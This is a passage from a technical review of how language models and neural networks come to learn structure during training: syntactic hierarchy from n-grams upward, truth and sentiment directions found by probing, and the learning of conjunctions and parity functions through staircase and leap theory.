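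That looks like models learn classes before individual words, but word frequency complicates this interpretation. Common words settle sooner than rare ones, and grammatical words such as "the" and "of" are both common and a class of their own. Papadimitriou and Prince say that their method can't separate the effect of word class from that of frequency. The match with part of speech also kept rising in OLMo 7B past the point where it peaked in Pythia.

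## Is sentence structure learned from the smallest units upward?

Language models learn to use the last word or two before they learn to use longer stretches of text. In an artificial grammar, a transformer also forms the hidden units of a sentence from the smallest upward. There is much less evidence that models learn phrases before clauses in ordinary language.

### Why a sentence can reverse the order

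In Saxe and colleagues' theory, a network separates animals from plants early because many items and properties support that split. In a sentence, the best-supported patterns are between nearby words. "The" directly limits what the next word can be, but the first word of a long sentence affects the last only through the structure that connects them. Each choice of wording in between weakens that link.

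In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculate how fast the link weakens in the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. A rule replaces it with a short string of symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those, and so on down to the visible tokens. Every level has v symbols, and every hidden symbol has m alternative rules, which the researchers draw at random and then keep fixed.

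In one of their set-ups, v is 32, m is 8 and every rule produces a pair, so three rounds of rules give a sentence of eight tokens. The last two tokens have the same parent, while the first and last have only the starting symbol in common. For each extra level up to the nearest common ancestor, the correlation between two tokens shrinks by a factor of 8. A training set also contains accidental correlations, which shrink as the number of sentences, P, grows. If the common ancestor is ℓ levels up, the real correlation stands out once P passes roughly:

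P = v × m^(2ℓ − 1)

| Distance from the last token | Levels to common ancestor | Sentences needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 16,000 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 1 million |

If two pairs of tokens correlate with the last token in the same way, they probably come from the same hidden symbol, and a network can treat them alike. It can then use correlations that involve hidden symbols instead of tokens, and so learn each level from the one below. Memorising whole strings would take far more data, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length.

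Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on such sentences, and the loss fell in steps near the predicted amounts of data. They also tested convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, by replacing groups of tokens in the input with other strings that the same hidden symbol could have produced. Once the training set was large enough for that symbol's level, the swap barely changed the activations in deeper layers. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to represent the hidden symbols and weren't just memorising longer strings.

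These experiments compared networks trained on different amounts of data, not checkpoints of one network. If every training sentence is new, the number of training steps is proportional to the amount of data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on new sentences throughout to predict every next token, and found the same sequence of stages. Each level took about m times as long to learn as the one below it.

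Correlations also weaken with distance in real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured them in TinyStories and Wikipedia articles. From the rate of decline, they predicted that using tokens twice as far back requires about 3.4 times as much data for TinyStories and about 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia. When they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths by these amounts, the curves nearly coincided. The test covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, and it doesn't show whether the models used phrases or just longer strings.

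Networks tend to learn the strongest patterns first, so they can learn a taxonomy from the top down and sentence structure from the bottom up. Both orders can occur in one model. For example, it could distinguish nouns from verbs before it distinguishes types of noun, and learn short phrases before the clauses that contain them.

### From word frequency to longer strings

An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a body of text. A unigram model uses only how common each word is, a bigram model uses the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four.

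Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, compared five training runs of a small GPT-2 model with n-gram counts. The models' predictions were most similar to unigram predictions around step 1,000, and later to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions, in that order. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained "of the first", and by step 10,000 most were coherent sentences.

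*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports the same sequence in over 1,400 checkpoints. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and between them used two training datasets. Some used Mamba or RWKV, architectures without a transformer's attention mechanism. The sequence therefore probably comes from the text and the task of predicting it rather than from the transformer architecture, although the Mamba and RWKV models were all small.

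Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the log-probability that each model gave to a word from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The fit was best early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence. At that point, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then dropped sharply, though the measures still explained at least half of the variation later in training.

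The influence of the measures changed in three phases:

1. The influence of word frequency rises steeply. Similarity in meaning also starts to matter, but 5-gram probability does not.
2. The influence of frequency falls while that of 5-grams rises.
3. Both change more slowly and begin to level off.

Larger models moved further away from word frequency in the second phase, while smaller ones continued to rely on it more.

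The bottom-up order applies better to grammar than to topic, because similarity also plays a role early in learning. Similarity is measured between a word and the average of all the words before it, so it captures something like the topic of the passage. A model may therefore learn that "nurse" is likely in a passage about hospitals before it can use the exact order of the last four words.

An n-gram need not be a phrase. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the string "the cabinet are on" is a 4-gram but not a grammatical unit. A model could therefore pass through every n-gram phase without forming a part-whole hierarchy.

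A language model could do well on grammar tests by reusing strings from its training text. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) therefore separates test phrases that occurred in the training text from those that didn't. If the model succeeded on the first group before the second, that would suggest it memorised phrases before it generalised.

The evidence for building upward would be stronger if long patterns were shown to depend on the short ones inside them. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) tested this with artificial data in LSTMs, an older type of language model. The networks had to learn that "either" requires a later "or". Networks trained with familiar phrases between the two words predicted "or" poorly when an unfamiliar phrase came there instead. They seem to have relied on the familiar phrases to learn the longer rule, which at first worked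 only when those phrases were present.

Speech models must first find the units in continuous sound. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which models learned to distinguish speech sounds before they learned to distinguish words. In one of them, syntax came later still. The learning periods overlapped, however. In the paper's own models of spoken Dutch, different levels of structure developed more in parallel when the training targets came from an earlier model's activations instead of directly from the sound. The order therefore depends partly on what a model has to predict.

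### A grammar with ambiguous sentences

In the random hierarchy model, every sentence has a tree of the same shape, so a network never has to infer where a unit begins. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes this simplification by letting rules produce either pairs or triples. This creates ambiguity like that in "the complex houses", where "houses" could be a noun or a verb.

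*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used this grammar to follow transformers during training. The grammar has eight symbols at each level and three rounds of rules. Every hidden symbol has two rules that produce a pair and 16 that produce a triple, with pairs and triples each produced half the time. Sentences have 8 to 27 tokens, and their trees can take 1,872 shapes.

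The transformer had to predict the last token from all the others, with no information about the hidden symbols. Parley tested it on new 27-token sentences made entirely of triples, a shape that only about one in 8,000 training sentences has. There are about 10^16 such sentences, so the model could not have memorised them all.

The inside–outside algorithm is the best possible method for this task. Its inside pass works upward, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of tokens. Its outside pass works downward, using the rest of the sentence to discard false readings and predict the missing token.

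The loss fell in stages. Parley took a checkpoint from each one and trained probes to read three hidden symbols:

| Stage | Checkpoint (step) | Hidden symbol that becomes readable | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | None of the three | Uses the last two visible tokens |
| 1b | 16,384 | The one above tokens 22–24 | Recognises the final triple |
| 2 | 262,144 | The one above tokens 19–21 | Uses the whole final group of nine |
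| 3 | 2,097,152 | The one above tokens 1–9 | Uses the whole sentence |

In stage 1a, the model predicts token 27 from tokens 25 and 26. The three might form a triple, or token 25 might end an earlier unit and tokens 26 and 27 form a pair. On average, two of the eight possible tokens would complete a permitted triple and two would complete a permitted pair. The model can't distinguish the two cases, so its predictions mix them. This confusion adds about 0.52 to the loss, by Parley's approximation.

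In stage 1b, the model begins to represent the symbol above tokens 22–24. If those three tokens form a unit, token 25 must start a new one. No unit has only one token, so tokens 25–27 must be a triple. The model still predicts from the same two tokens but now applies the right rule to them.

In stage 2, the symbol above tokens 19–21 also becomes readable. The last nine tokens form three triples with a common parent. Once the model has the symbols for the first two triples, only some symbols are possible for the third, which leaves fewer candidates for the last token of that triple.

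**Stage 3.** The same reasoning now works one level higher. The symbols above tokens 1–9 and 10–18 limit which symbol can stand above the last nine, and that in turn limits the final token. (Parley's probe tracked the first of these.)

The model learns the deepest symbol, the one furthest from the visible tokens, last for two reasons. The model has to infer this symbol from the ones below it, and the symbol gives only weak information about the final token because several choices of rule lie between them. Cagnetta and Wyart's formula shows how quickly that information weakens with depth when the tree shape is fixed. Parley leaves open how much data each stage needs when the shape varies.

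The loss also levelled off close to the values Parley had calculated for a predictor with the same information, so the transformer probably uses these symbols in its predictions.

### Which layers become active

Parley also trained a new readout on each layer's activations to see how early in the network the final token could be predicted. Early in training, the prediction improved almost entirely in the first few layers. By stage 3, probes could read the deepest symbol from the middle layer onward, and the second half of the network used it to refine the prediction. This pattern held for transformers with 6 and 12 layers, and it resembles the upward and downward passes of the inside–outside algorithm.

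When Parley trained a three-layer transformer on sentences with only one tree shape, the network organised its computation more simply. The first layer was enough for the best prediction at the first stage, the second layer at the second stage, and the third layer at the third. With varied shapes, three layers never quite reached the best possible loss, even after about 10 million steps. Ambiguity therefore changes how the network organises the computation, but the network still learns the small units first.

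### Do the levels have to come in stages?

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small transformers on several hand-written grammars and measured the loss separately for each subgrammar, a part of the grammar that generates its own strings. They found that the losses fell in parallel rather than starting with the smallest units. They also proved that the total loss is a sum of terms for the subgrammars, so the training objective doesn't force a model to finish learning one part before it starts another.

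Schulz and colleagues point to two differences from Cagnetta and Wyart's work. Their own grammars are recursive, so a unit can contain another unit of the same kind, and their models predict every token instead of only the last. Predicting every token can't be the whole explanation, since *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* also found stages with next-token prediction. The number of rules may also matter. If each symbol has only two or three alternatives, the formulas predict much smaller gaps between levels, and the stages could be hard to tell apart.

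### What an artificial grammar leaves out

Parley's grammar has no meanings, no topics and no recursion, and all its rules of the same kind are equally common. In real text, some words and constructions are thousands of times more common than others, so a model trained on it might learn a common long construction before a rare short one. GPT-2 learns relative clauses later than verb classes, which may be because relative clauses are longer or because they are rarer.

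The rules are also context-free, so the ways to rewrite a symbol don't depend on the symbols around it. Cagnetta and Wyart note that such rules describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages.

In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how much of real text a tree can capture. They built language models that combine tokens through a tree and trained them on TinyStories. With up to about eight tokens of context, these models predicted the next token about as well as is possible, according to the best estimates. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better than the tree models, though Das and colleagues say poor training settings for the tree models could explain part of the gap.

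## When does a model learn to separate true from false?

A model can't tell true statements from false ones before it knows some facts. If it hasn't learned the capital of France, it can't tell that "The capital of France is Rome" is false. So although the opposition between true and false is simple to state, a model may not learn it early. In small transformers trained on artificial data, a truth signal appears long after the model learns the facts. In Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on ordinary text, the two develop together.

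### Why predicting text rewards a truth signal

Pretraining text doesn't come with labels for true and false, so something else must lead a model to track truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict later statements better if it works out whether the earlier ones are true.

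In 2,913 news articles with labelled events, about 2.1% of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence that false statements cluster, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The rebels did not attack", the attack would be labelled false, but the sentence may well be true. The result could mean only that events that didn't happen cluster in certain articles.

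The main experiments use artificial four-token sequences, such as "France Paris Italy Rome", in which each of two subjects is followed by an attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct in a true sequence and random in a false one. The share of true sequences is ρ.

Suppose a model has memorised every fact and must predict the last token, which could be any of A attributes. If it ignores whether the first pair is true, its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest evenly. Its loss is then −log ρ on a true sequence and −log(1 − ρ) + log A on a false one. A model that uses the first pair has a loss of 0 on a true sequence and log A on a false one. When A is large, the average saving is:

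H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ. With base-2 logarithms, the saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are. The model gains nothing if every sequence is true. It also gains nothing before it has memorised some facts, because it can't yet tell whether the first pair is correct.

### How a small transformer computes truth

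Ravfogel and colleagues first analyse a transformer with one layer. Its attention step, which lets a token draw on earlier ones, simply averages information from all the tokens so far. After training, each token contributes roughly the following:

| Token | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | France |
| Paris | France | Paris |
| Rome | Italy | Rome |

For "France Paris", everything cancels. For "France Rome", nothing does, so the activations are longer.

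No single direction can separate true from false at this point. The true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome contain the same four tokens as the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. Since each token makes a fixed contribution, the activations for the two true pairs add up to the same total as those for the two false pairs. Any direction that puts both true pairs above a threshold must also put at least one false pair above it. (This is the XOR pattern again, since a pair is false when exactly one of its two tokens has changed.)

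The next step is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations to a fixed length. Suppose the activations also contain two perpendicular parts of length 1, one for the current token and one for its position. If the other contributions have size 1, they cancel for a true pair, leaving a total length of √2. For a false pair, the total length is √3. After rescaling to length 1, the position part has length 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one. A probe can now separate true pairs from false ones with a threshold on the position part alone.

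The rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one, which is how the truth signal lowers the loss.

### Facts first, then truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer transformer on 512 subjects, with ρ at 0.99. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and completed over 99% of the true sequences correctly. But it was just as confident in the correct attribute when the sequence was false. A probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident on false sequences. By then it had been trained on almost a million sequences, about 10,000 of them false.

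The length of the delay depends on the data. With ρ at 0.999, the truth signal appeared even later, and with ρ at 1 it never appeared. This fits the formula for the saving, but the saving can't be the whole explanation, because in the simplified transformer, where attention is fixed, a truth signal formed even when every training sequence was true.

More realistic models also memorised the facts first, then developed a truth signal. The researchers trained transformers with two to nine layers on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, and paired true statements with true ones and false with false. The result shows that the order doesn't depend on four-token sequences, but the researchers still built the clustering of true and false statements into the data.

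In these experiments, the true attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. A model that learned this way would therefore treat a widely repeated misconception as true.

### Truth in pretrained models

The truth signal in large models comes from training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with its trained weights and with random ones. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random one.

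Ravfogel and colleagues also found that in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, the correct answer was about 4.6 times as likely after two true statements as after two false ones. Steering the model from "false" towards "true" tended to raise that probability, even after false statements. So the model's predictions are sensitive to this direction, as the hypothesis requires.

Their evidence about timing comes from checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones (the difference in entropy), and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true:

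| Step | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases here, because uncertainty after false statements keeps growing when memorisation has almost levelled off. The resemblance is weak. The model reached half of its final score on facts just after step 5,000, and the probe made half of its final improvement over chance by step 10,000. The order reverses at 90%, which the probe reached by step 60,000 and the score on facts reached by step 80,000.

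Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps meeting new facts. It might learn each fact before it can recognise a false version of it, but averaging over facts would hide this. Sorting the facts by when the model memorised them, then probing each group separately, could show whether this happens. They also found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia. The signal grew gradually over many layers, so a large model may compute truth differently.

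Results from fully trained models also suggest that a model separates true from false better when it knows the facts. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for a single truth axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The axis had an AUC of 0.94 on 45 pairs of statements about facts the model could complete, but only 0.79 on CounterFact, where the model could complete about a third of the facts sampled. The two sets differ in other ways too, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

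*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth becomes readable in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic and counting. This finding is about the order across layers, not the order during training. Still, it means that a study that probes only one layer could miss some kinds of truth, and that truth may not emerge at a single point in training.

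A model's answers can also get worse during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted checkpoints of OLMo 3 with correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then tested the checkpoints on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that relies on what sounds true will do badly on these. Accuracy rose and fell during training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A checkpoint may therefore pass such a test and later ones fail it. The test measures answers, so the truth direction could be stable while the model sometimes relies on something else.

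### Truth under negation

Negation separates two things that are identical in simple sentences: whether the subject and its description match, and whether the sentence is true.

| Sentence | Match | Negated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The Sun is a planet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Sun is not a star | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Sun is not a planet | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the XOR of the two before it, so a direction that tracks matches will classify every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

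Vicidomini found that a direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but only 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked a false negated sentence above a true one about 92% of the time. A direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954 on negated sentences. The fully trained model therefore encodes the truth of negated sentences, but a probe trained only on affirmative ones would miss it.

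The general direction comes from two average shifts in the activations. The first, t_A, goes from false to true affirmative sentences, and the second, t_N, does the same for negated ones. Both shifts move towards "true", but the first also moves towards "match" and the second moves away from it. Adding them leaves truth, and subtracting them leaves match:

truth ∝ t_A + t_N

match ∝ t_A − t_N

The cosine between the two shifts was −0.415, so they point partly in opposite directions. If the shifts are equally long, their match component is about 1.6 times as long as their truth component. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs without labelling which were negated, the dominant axis was also very close to the match direction (a cosine of 0.96) and far from the general truth direction (0.16).

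If models learn strong patterns first, they should represent matches before they represent the truth of negated sentences. But this evidence comes from one fully trained model, and the strength of its directions doesn't show when they formed. Scoring both directions on negated sentences at each training checkpoint would test the prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences can't be used for this test because they contain no negation.

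A model probably learns to separate true from false before its answers show it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which often answer questions with negation incorrectly. Both contain components that process negation correctly, but attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers disabled this attention. A checkpoint could therefore fail a negation test after it has learned to handle negation internally.

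### Antonyms

Lexical opposites such as "hot" and "cold" don't depend on facts in the same way, but they pose a different problem because they appear in similar contexts. Soup, weather and water can all be either. Opposites also appear near each other, which *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) measured in 17.7 million English sentences. Among adjectives, 97% of antonym pairs occurred in the same sentence more often than chance would predict, compared with 76% of synonym pairs, and the average association was about 19 times as strong for antonyms. Antonyms also tended to be closer together, with the more common word first.

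Both patterns could place antonyms close together in a model's activations. Saxe and colleagues' theory suggests that the model would then learn the contrast between them late. If "hot" and "cold" each occur in 10 contexts and share 8, the contrast has an eigenvalue of 10 − 8 = 2. For two words that share only 2 of their 10 contexts, the eigenvalue is 8, and the network would learn the contrast in half the time. So a model might learn that "hot" and "cold" both describe temperature long before it learns how they differ.

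However, antonyms are easy to recognise as a pair. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) trained probes to classify pairs of words as antonyms, synonyms, broader terms, narrower terms or unrelated. Antonyms were the easiest relation to classify in all three models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over the layers was 91% for antonyms and 72% for synonyms.

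This doesn't show that "hot" and "cold" lie at opposite ends of a direction. The probe may have detected pairs that often occur together, and Cao and colleagues warn that models could use the same shortcut in tests of antonymy. The models had also finished training, and no published study seems to have followed a direction such as hot–cold across checkpoints. Liu and colleagues' 91 tasks, for example, include logical negation but neither antonyms nor sentiment.

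### Sentiment and emotion

A model probably learns to separate positive from negative sentiment earlier than true from false, because so many words are positive or negative. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that several methods gave nearly the same direction for sentiment in trained models, and that 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives were enough to find it.

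For timing, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed OLMo 2 1B every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The sentiment test used pairs such as "excellent food" and "terrible food". One moral test compared loaded words with neutral ones ("betrayed" and "greeted"). In another, the moral meaning depended on context, as in lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. The last column shows how well a classifier could do from the words alone, without the model:

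| Distinction | First step at 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral word | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Correct or incorrect syntax | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

Sentiment comes early here, but the order of the dates exactly follows the last column. Reblitz-Richardson therefore warns that the dates may reflect how easily the answer can be guessed from individual words. The fixed 70% threshold adds to the problem, because the sentiment probe reaches it after 42% of its final improvement over chance, while the probe for moral meaning in context needs 74%. In a stricter test, the probe was trained on three types of moral sentence and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. It passed 70% by step 3,000, only one checkpoint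 after sentiment.

OLMo 2 1B and Pythia-6.9B both process about 2 million tokens per step, so their steps are roughly comparable. At step 3,000, Ravfogel and colleagues' truth probe was still only slightly above chance, with an AUC of 0.59. This suggests that models learn sentiment before truth, but the models, tests and scores all differ, and the sentiment curve comes from a single run of the probe. Testing both distinctions on the same checkpoints would give much stronger evidence.

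Steering experiments give later dates. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to steer checkpoints of Crystal, an open 7-billion-parameter model, towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted. Anger and fear still became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, for which steering also had weaker effects. Steering towards correct answers on multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it only at later ones.

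These dates may depend on the method. She and colleagues used the same steering strength for every emotion and checkpoint, and a strength that suits a late checkpoint may be wrong for an early one. They also briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it.

A model may also learn an opposition long before it starts to act on it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2 32B from different stages of post-training. A positive–negative direction influenced the model's choices much more strongly after preference optimisation, when the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The direction seems to have existed before that stage.

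## Which conjunctions are learned late?

Networks tend to learn a conjunction late when none of its parts predicts the answer alone. A red shape is more likely than a blue one to be a red square, so a network can make progress on "red and square" by learning to detect red. With "red or square but not both", if the features are independent and each is present half the time, colour alone doesn't predict the answer, so the network has to learn to use both features together.

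The frequencies matter as much as the logic. If both features are rare, most of XOR becomes easy and most of AND becomes hard.

### AND and XOR as sums of products

Let x1 be +1 for a red shape and −1 for a blue one, and let x2 be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Then:

AND = (1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2) ÷ 4

XOR = (1 − x1x2) ÷ 2

| Shape | x1 | x2 | x1x2 | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
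| Red circle | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

If we also write the answer to XOR as +1 or −1, it is just −x1x2.

We can write any function of such inputs as a weighted sum of products of the inputs in exactly one way. When all input combinations are equally common, the coefficient of a product is the average of the function times that product, so it measures how strongly the two are correlated. The coefficient of x1 is 1/4 for AND and zero for XOR.

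A model that has learned only the single-variable terms of AND outputs (1 + x1 + x2) ÷ 4. This is 0.75 for the red square, 0.25 for the red circle and the blue square, and −0.25 for the blue circle, so a threshold at 0.5 gives the right answer for all four. The single-variable terms account for two-thirds of the variation in AND. For XOR, the best model of this kind outputs 0.5 for every shape.

In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) worked out how a deep linear network learns AND when each input is an angle that counts as "true" over half the circle. The network learns one mode, the sum of the two single-input signals, along the same S-shaped curve as in Saxe and colleagues' theory. For XOR, the same calculation gives no modes, so a linear network learns nothing.

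### Staircases and leaps

XOR requires no search when there are only two inputs. It becomes difficult to learn when a network has many inputs and only a few of them matter. A parity extends XOR to k inputs by taking their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1.

Suppose the label is the product of three unknown inputs out of 50. There are 19,600 possible trios. A trio with two correct inputs has zero correlation with the label, as does a trio with none, so testing a trio doesn't show whether it is partly correct.

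Some functions contain smaller products that make this search unnecessary. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of these functions. A function has the staircase property if each of its products of two or more variables is another of its products multiplied by one new variable. The coefficients must also lie within a limited range. For example, x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has this property, and a network can find x1 first, then x2, then x3.

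*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one variable not in any earlier product. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 lacks the staircase property because it has no product of three variables, but it has the merged version because all four variables appear before the long product. The function x1 + x1x2x3 has neither property because its second product adds two new variables at once.

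For very wide two-layer networks, the merged-staircase property is provably necessary for learning a function from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. It is also sufficient, except for certain degenerate choices of coefficients.

The leap measures how far a function falls short of this. To find it, we put the products in the order that keeps the largest number of new variables at any step as small as possible. That largest number is the leap, as Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define it. They conjecture that with d inputs, the number of training steps grows as:

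d^max(leap − 1, 1)

The table shows what this implies, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Function | New variables at each step | Leap | Doubling d multiplies the steps by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| XOR (x1x2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| x1x2x3x4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In this theory, the number of steps needed to learn AND and XOR grows at nearly the same rate with the number of inputs, d. XOR takes longer, but only by a factor logarithmic in d. The large gaps begin with parities of three variables. Adding a smaller product to the function can remove these gaps. For example, replacing x1x2x3x4 with x1x2 + x1x2x3x4 lowers the leap from 4 to 2, so the number of steps grows in proportion to d instead of d³.

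The conjecture covers fully connected networks trained with squared error on a new example at every step. The inputs must be independent and either evenly balanced or standard normal, and the target function may depend on only a small, fixed number of them. Abbe and colleagues prove a version for a class of functions of normally distributed inputs. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with limits on the size of the weights.

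The leap measures how hard it is to find the relevant inputs but not how hard it is to combine them, which can be difficult when there are many. An AND of ten balanced inputs has a leap of 1, but it is true for only one example in 1,024, so its correlation with each input is weak. Such a conjunction could be learned late despite its low leap.

### The same product, alone and in a staircase

Abbe and colleagues (2021) trained the same network, with five layers of 40 units, on each of two functions of 30 inputs, using the same settings for both. One function was the product of the first ten inputs. The other was the staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and so on, ending with that same product.

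The network never did better than chance on the lone product, but its error on the staircase fell almost to zero. During training, the coefficients of the products in the network's output rose in order of length, with the product of ten last.

So the network could represent this ten-way conjunction, but it learned it only when the training signal included the shorter ones. The results held when the researchers reused a fixed set of 60,000 examples and scaled the two functions to the same overall size. The accompanying theorem guarantees that a special kind of network can learn any staircase in polynomial time, but the bound has an exponent of 172,368, which is too loose to predict practical training times.

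In a later simulation with 100 inputs, the 2023 paper used a function with larger gaps between its terms, which were x1 and the products of the first five, nine and fourteen inputs. The network learned the four terms in that order, and the error stayed nearly flat for a long time before each new drop. These experiments are good evidence that shorter products can help a network learn longer ones, but weaker evidence about how often natural data contain such a sequence.

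### Hidden progress on parities

A network can learn a short parity without a staircase, though its accuracy may stay at chance for most of training. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four variables among 10 to 30 inputs. For every combination of network, batch size and type of starting weights they listed, at least one learning rate led to success in 20% or more of trials, usually after a long plateau and a sudden improvement. (A few kinds of network needed larger batches.)

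No run in a million trials succeeded almost immediately. A few would have if the plateau were a random search, which is what it looks like. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which training examples the network received.

Barak and colleagues show how steady progress can stay invisible in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers its own group of inputs, and each group contains one relevant input. If training follows the average gradient over all possible examples, the weight on each relevant input grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, and the irrelevant weights don't change. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, every relevant weight w follows the same equation:

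dw/dt = w², so w = 1 ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. A normal approximation to the irrelevant part of each sum gives:

| Share of training time elapsed | Relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.00% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.03% |
| 97% | 35 | 51% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.7% | 300 | 99.6% |

By the time accuracy reaches 51%, the relevant weights have grown 35-fold and only 3% of training remains. The change would be visible in the weights long before that. In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start also rose steadily during the plateau.

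In a network with suitable starting weights, even the first average gradient is slightly larger for the relevant inputs than for the others. This difference shrinks rapidly as the parity involves more variables, so detecting it takes a huge number of examples. The point at which accuracy rises therefore marks the end of a long process. The plateau was absent, however, in wide networks whose units computed a power of their input.

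### How the data change the order

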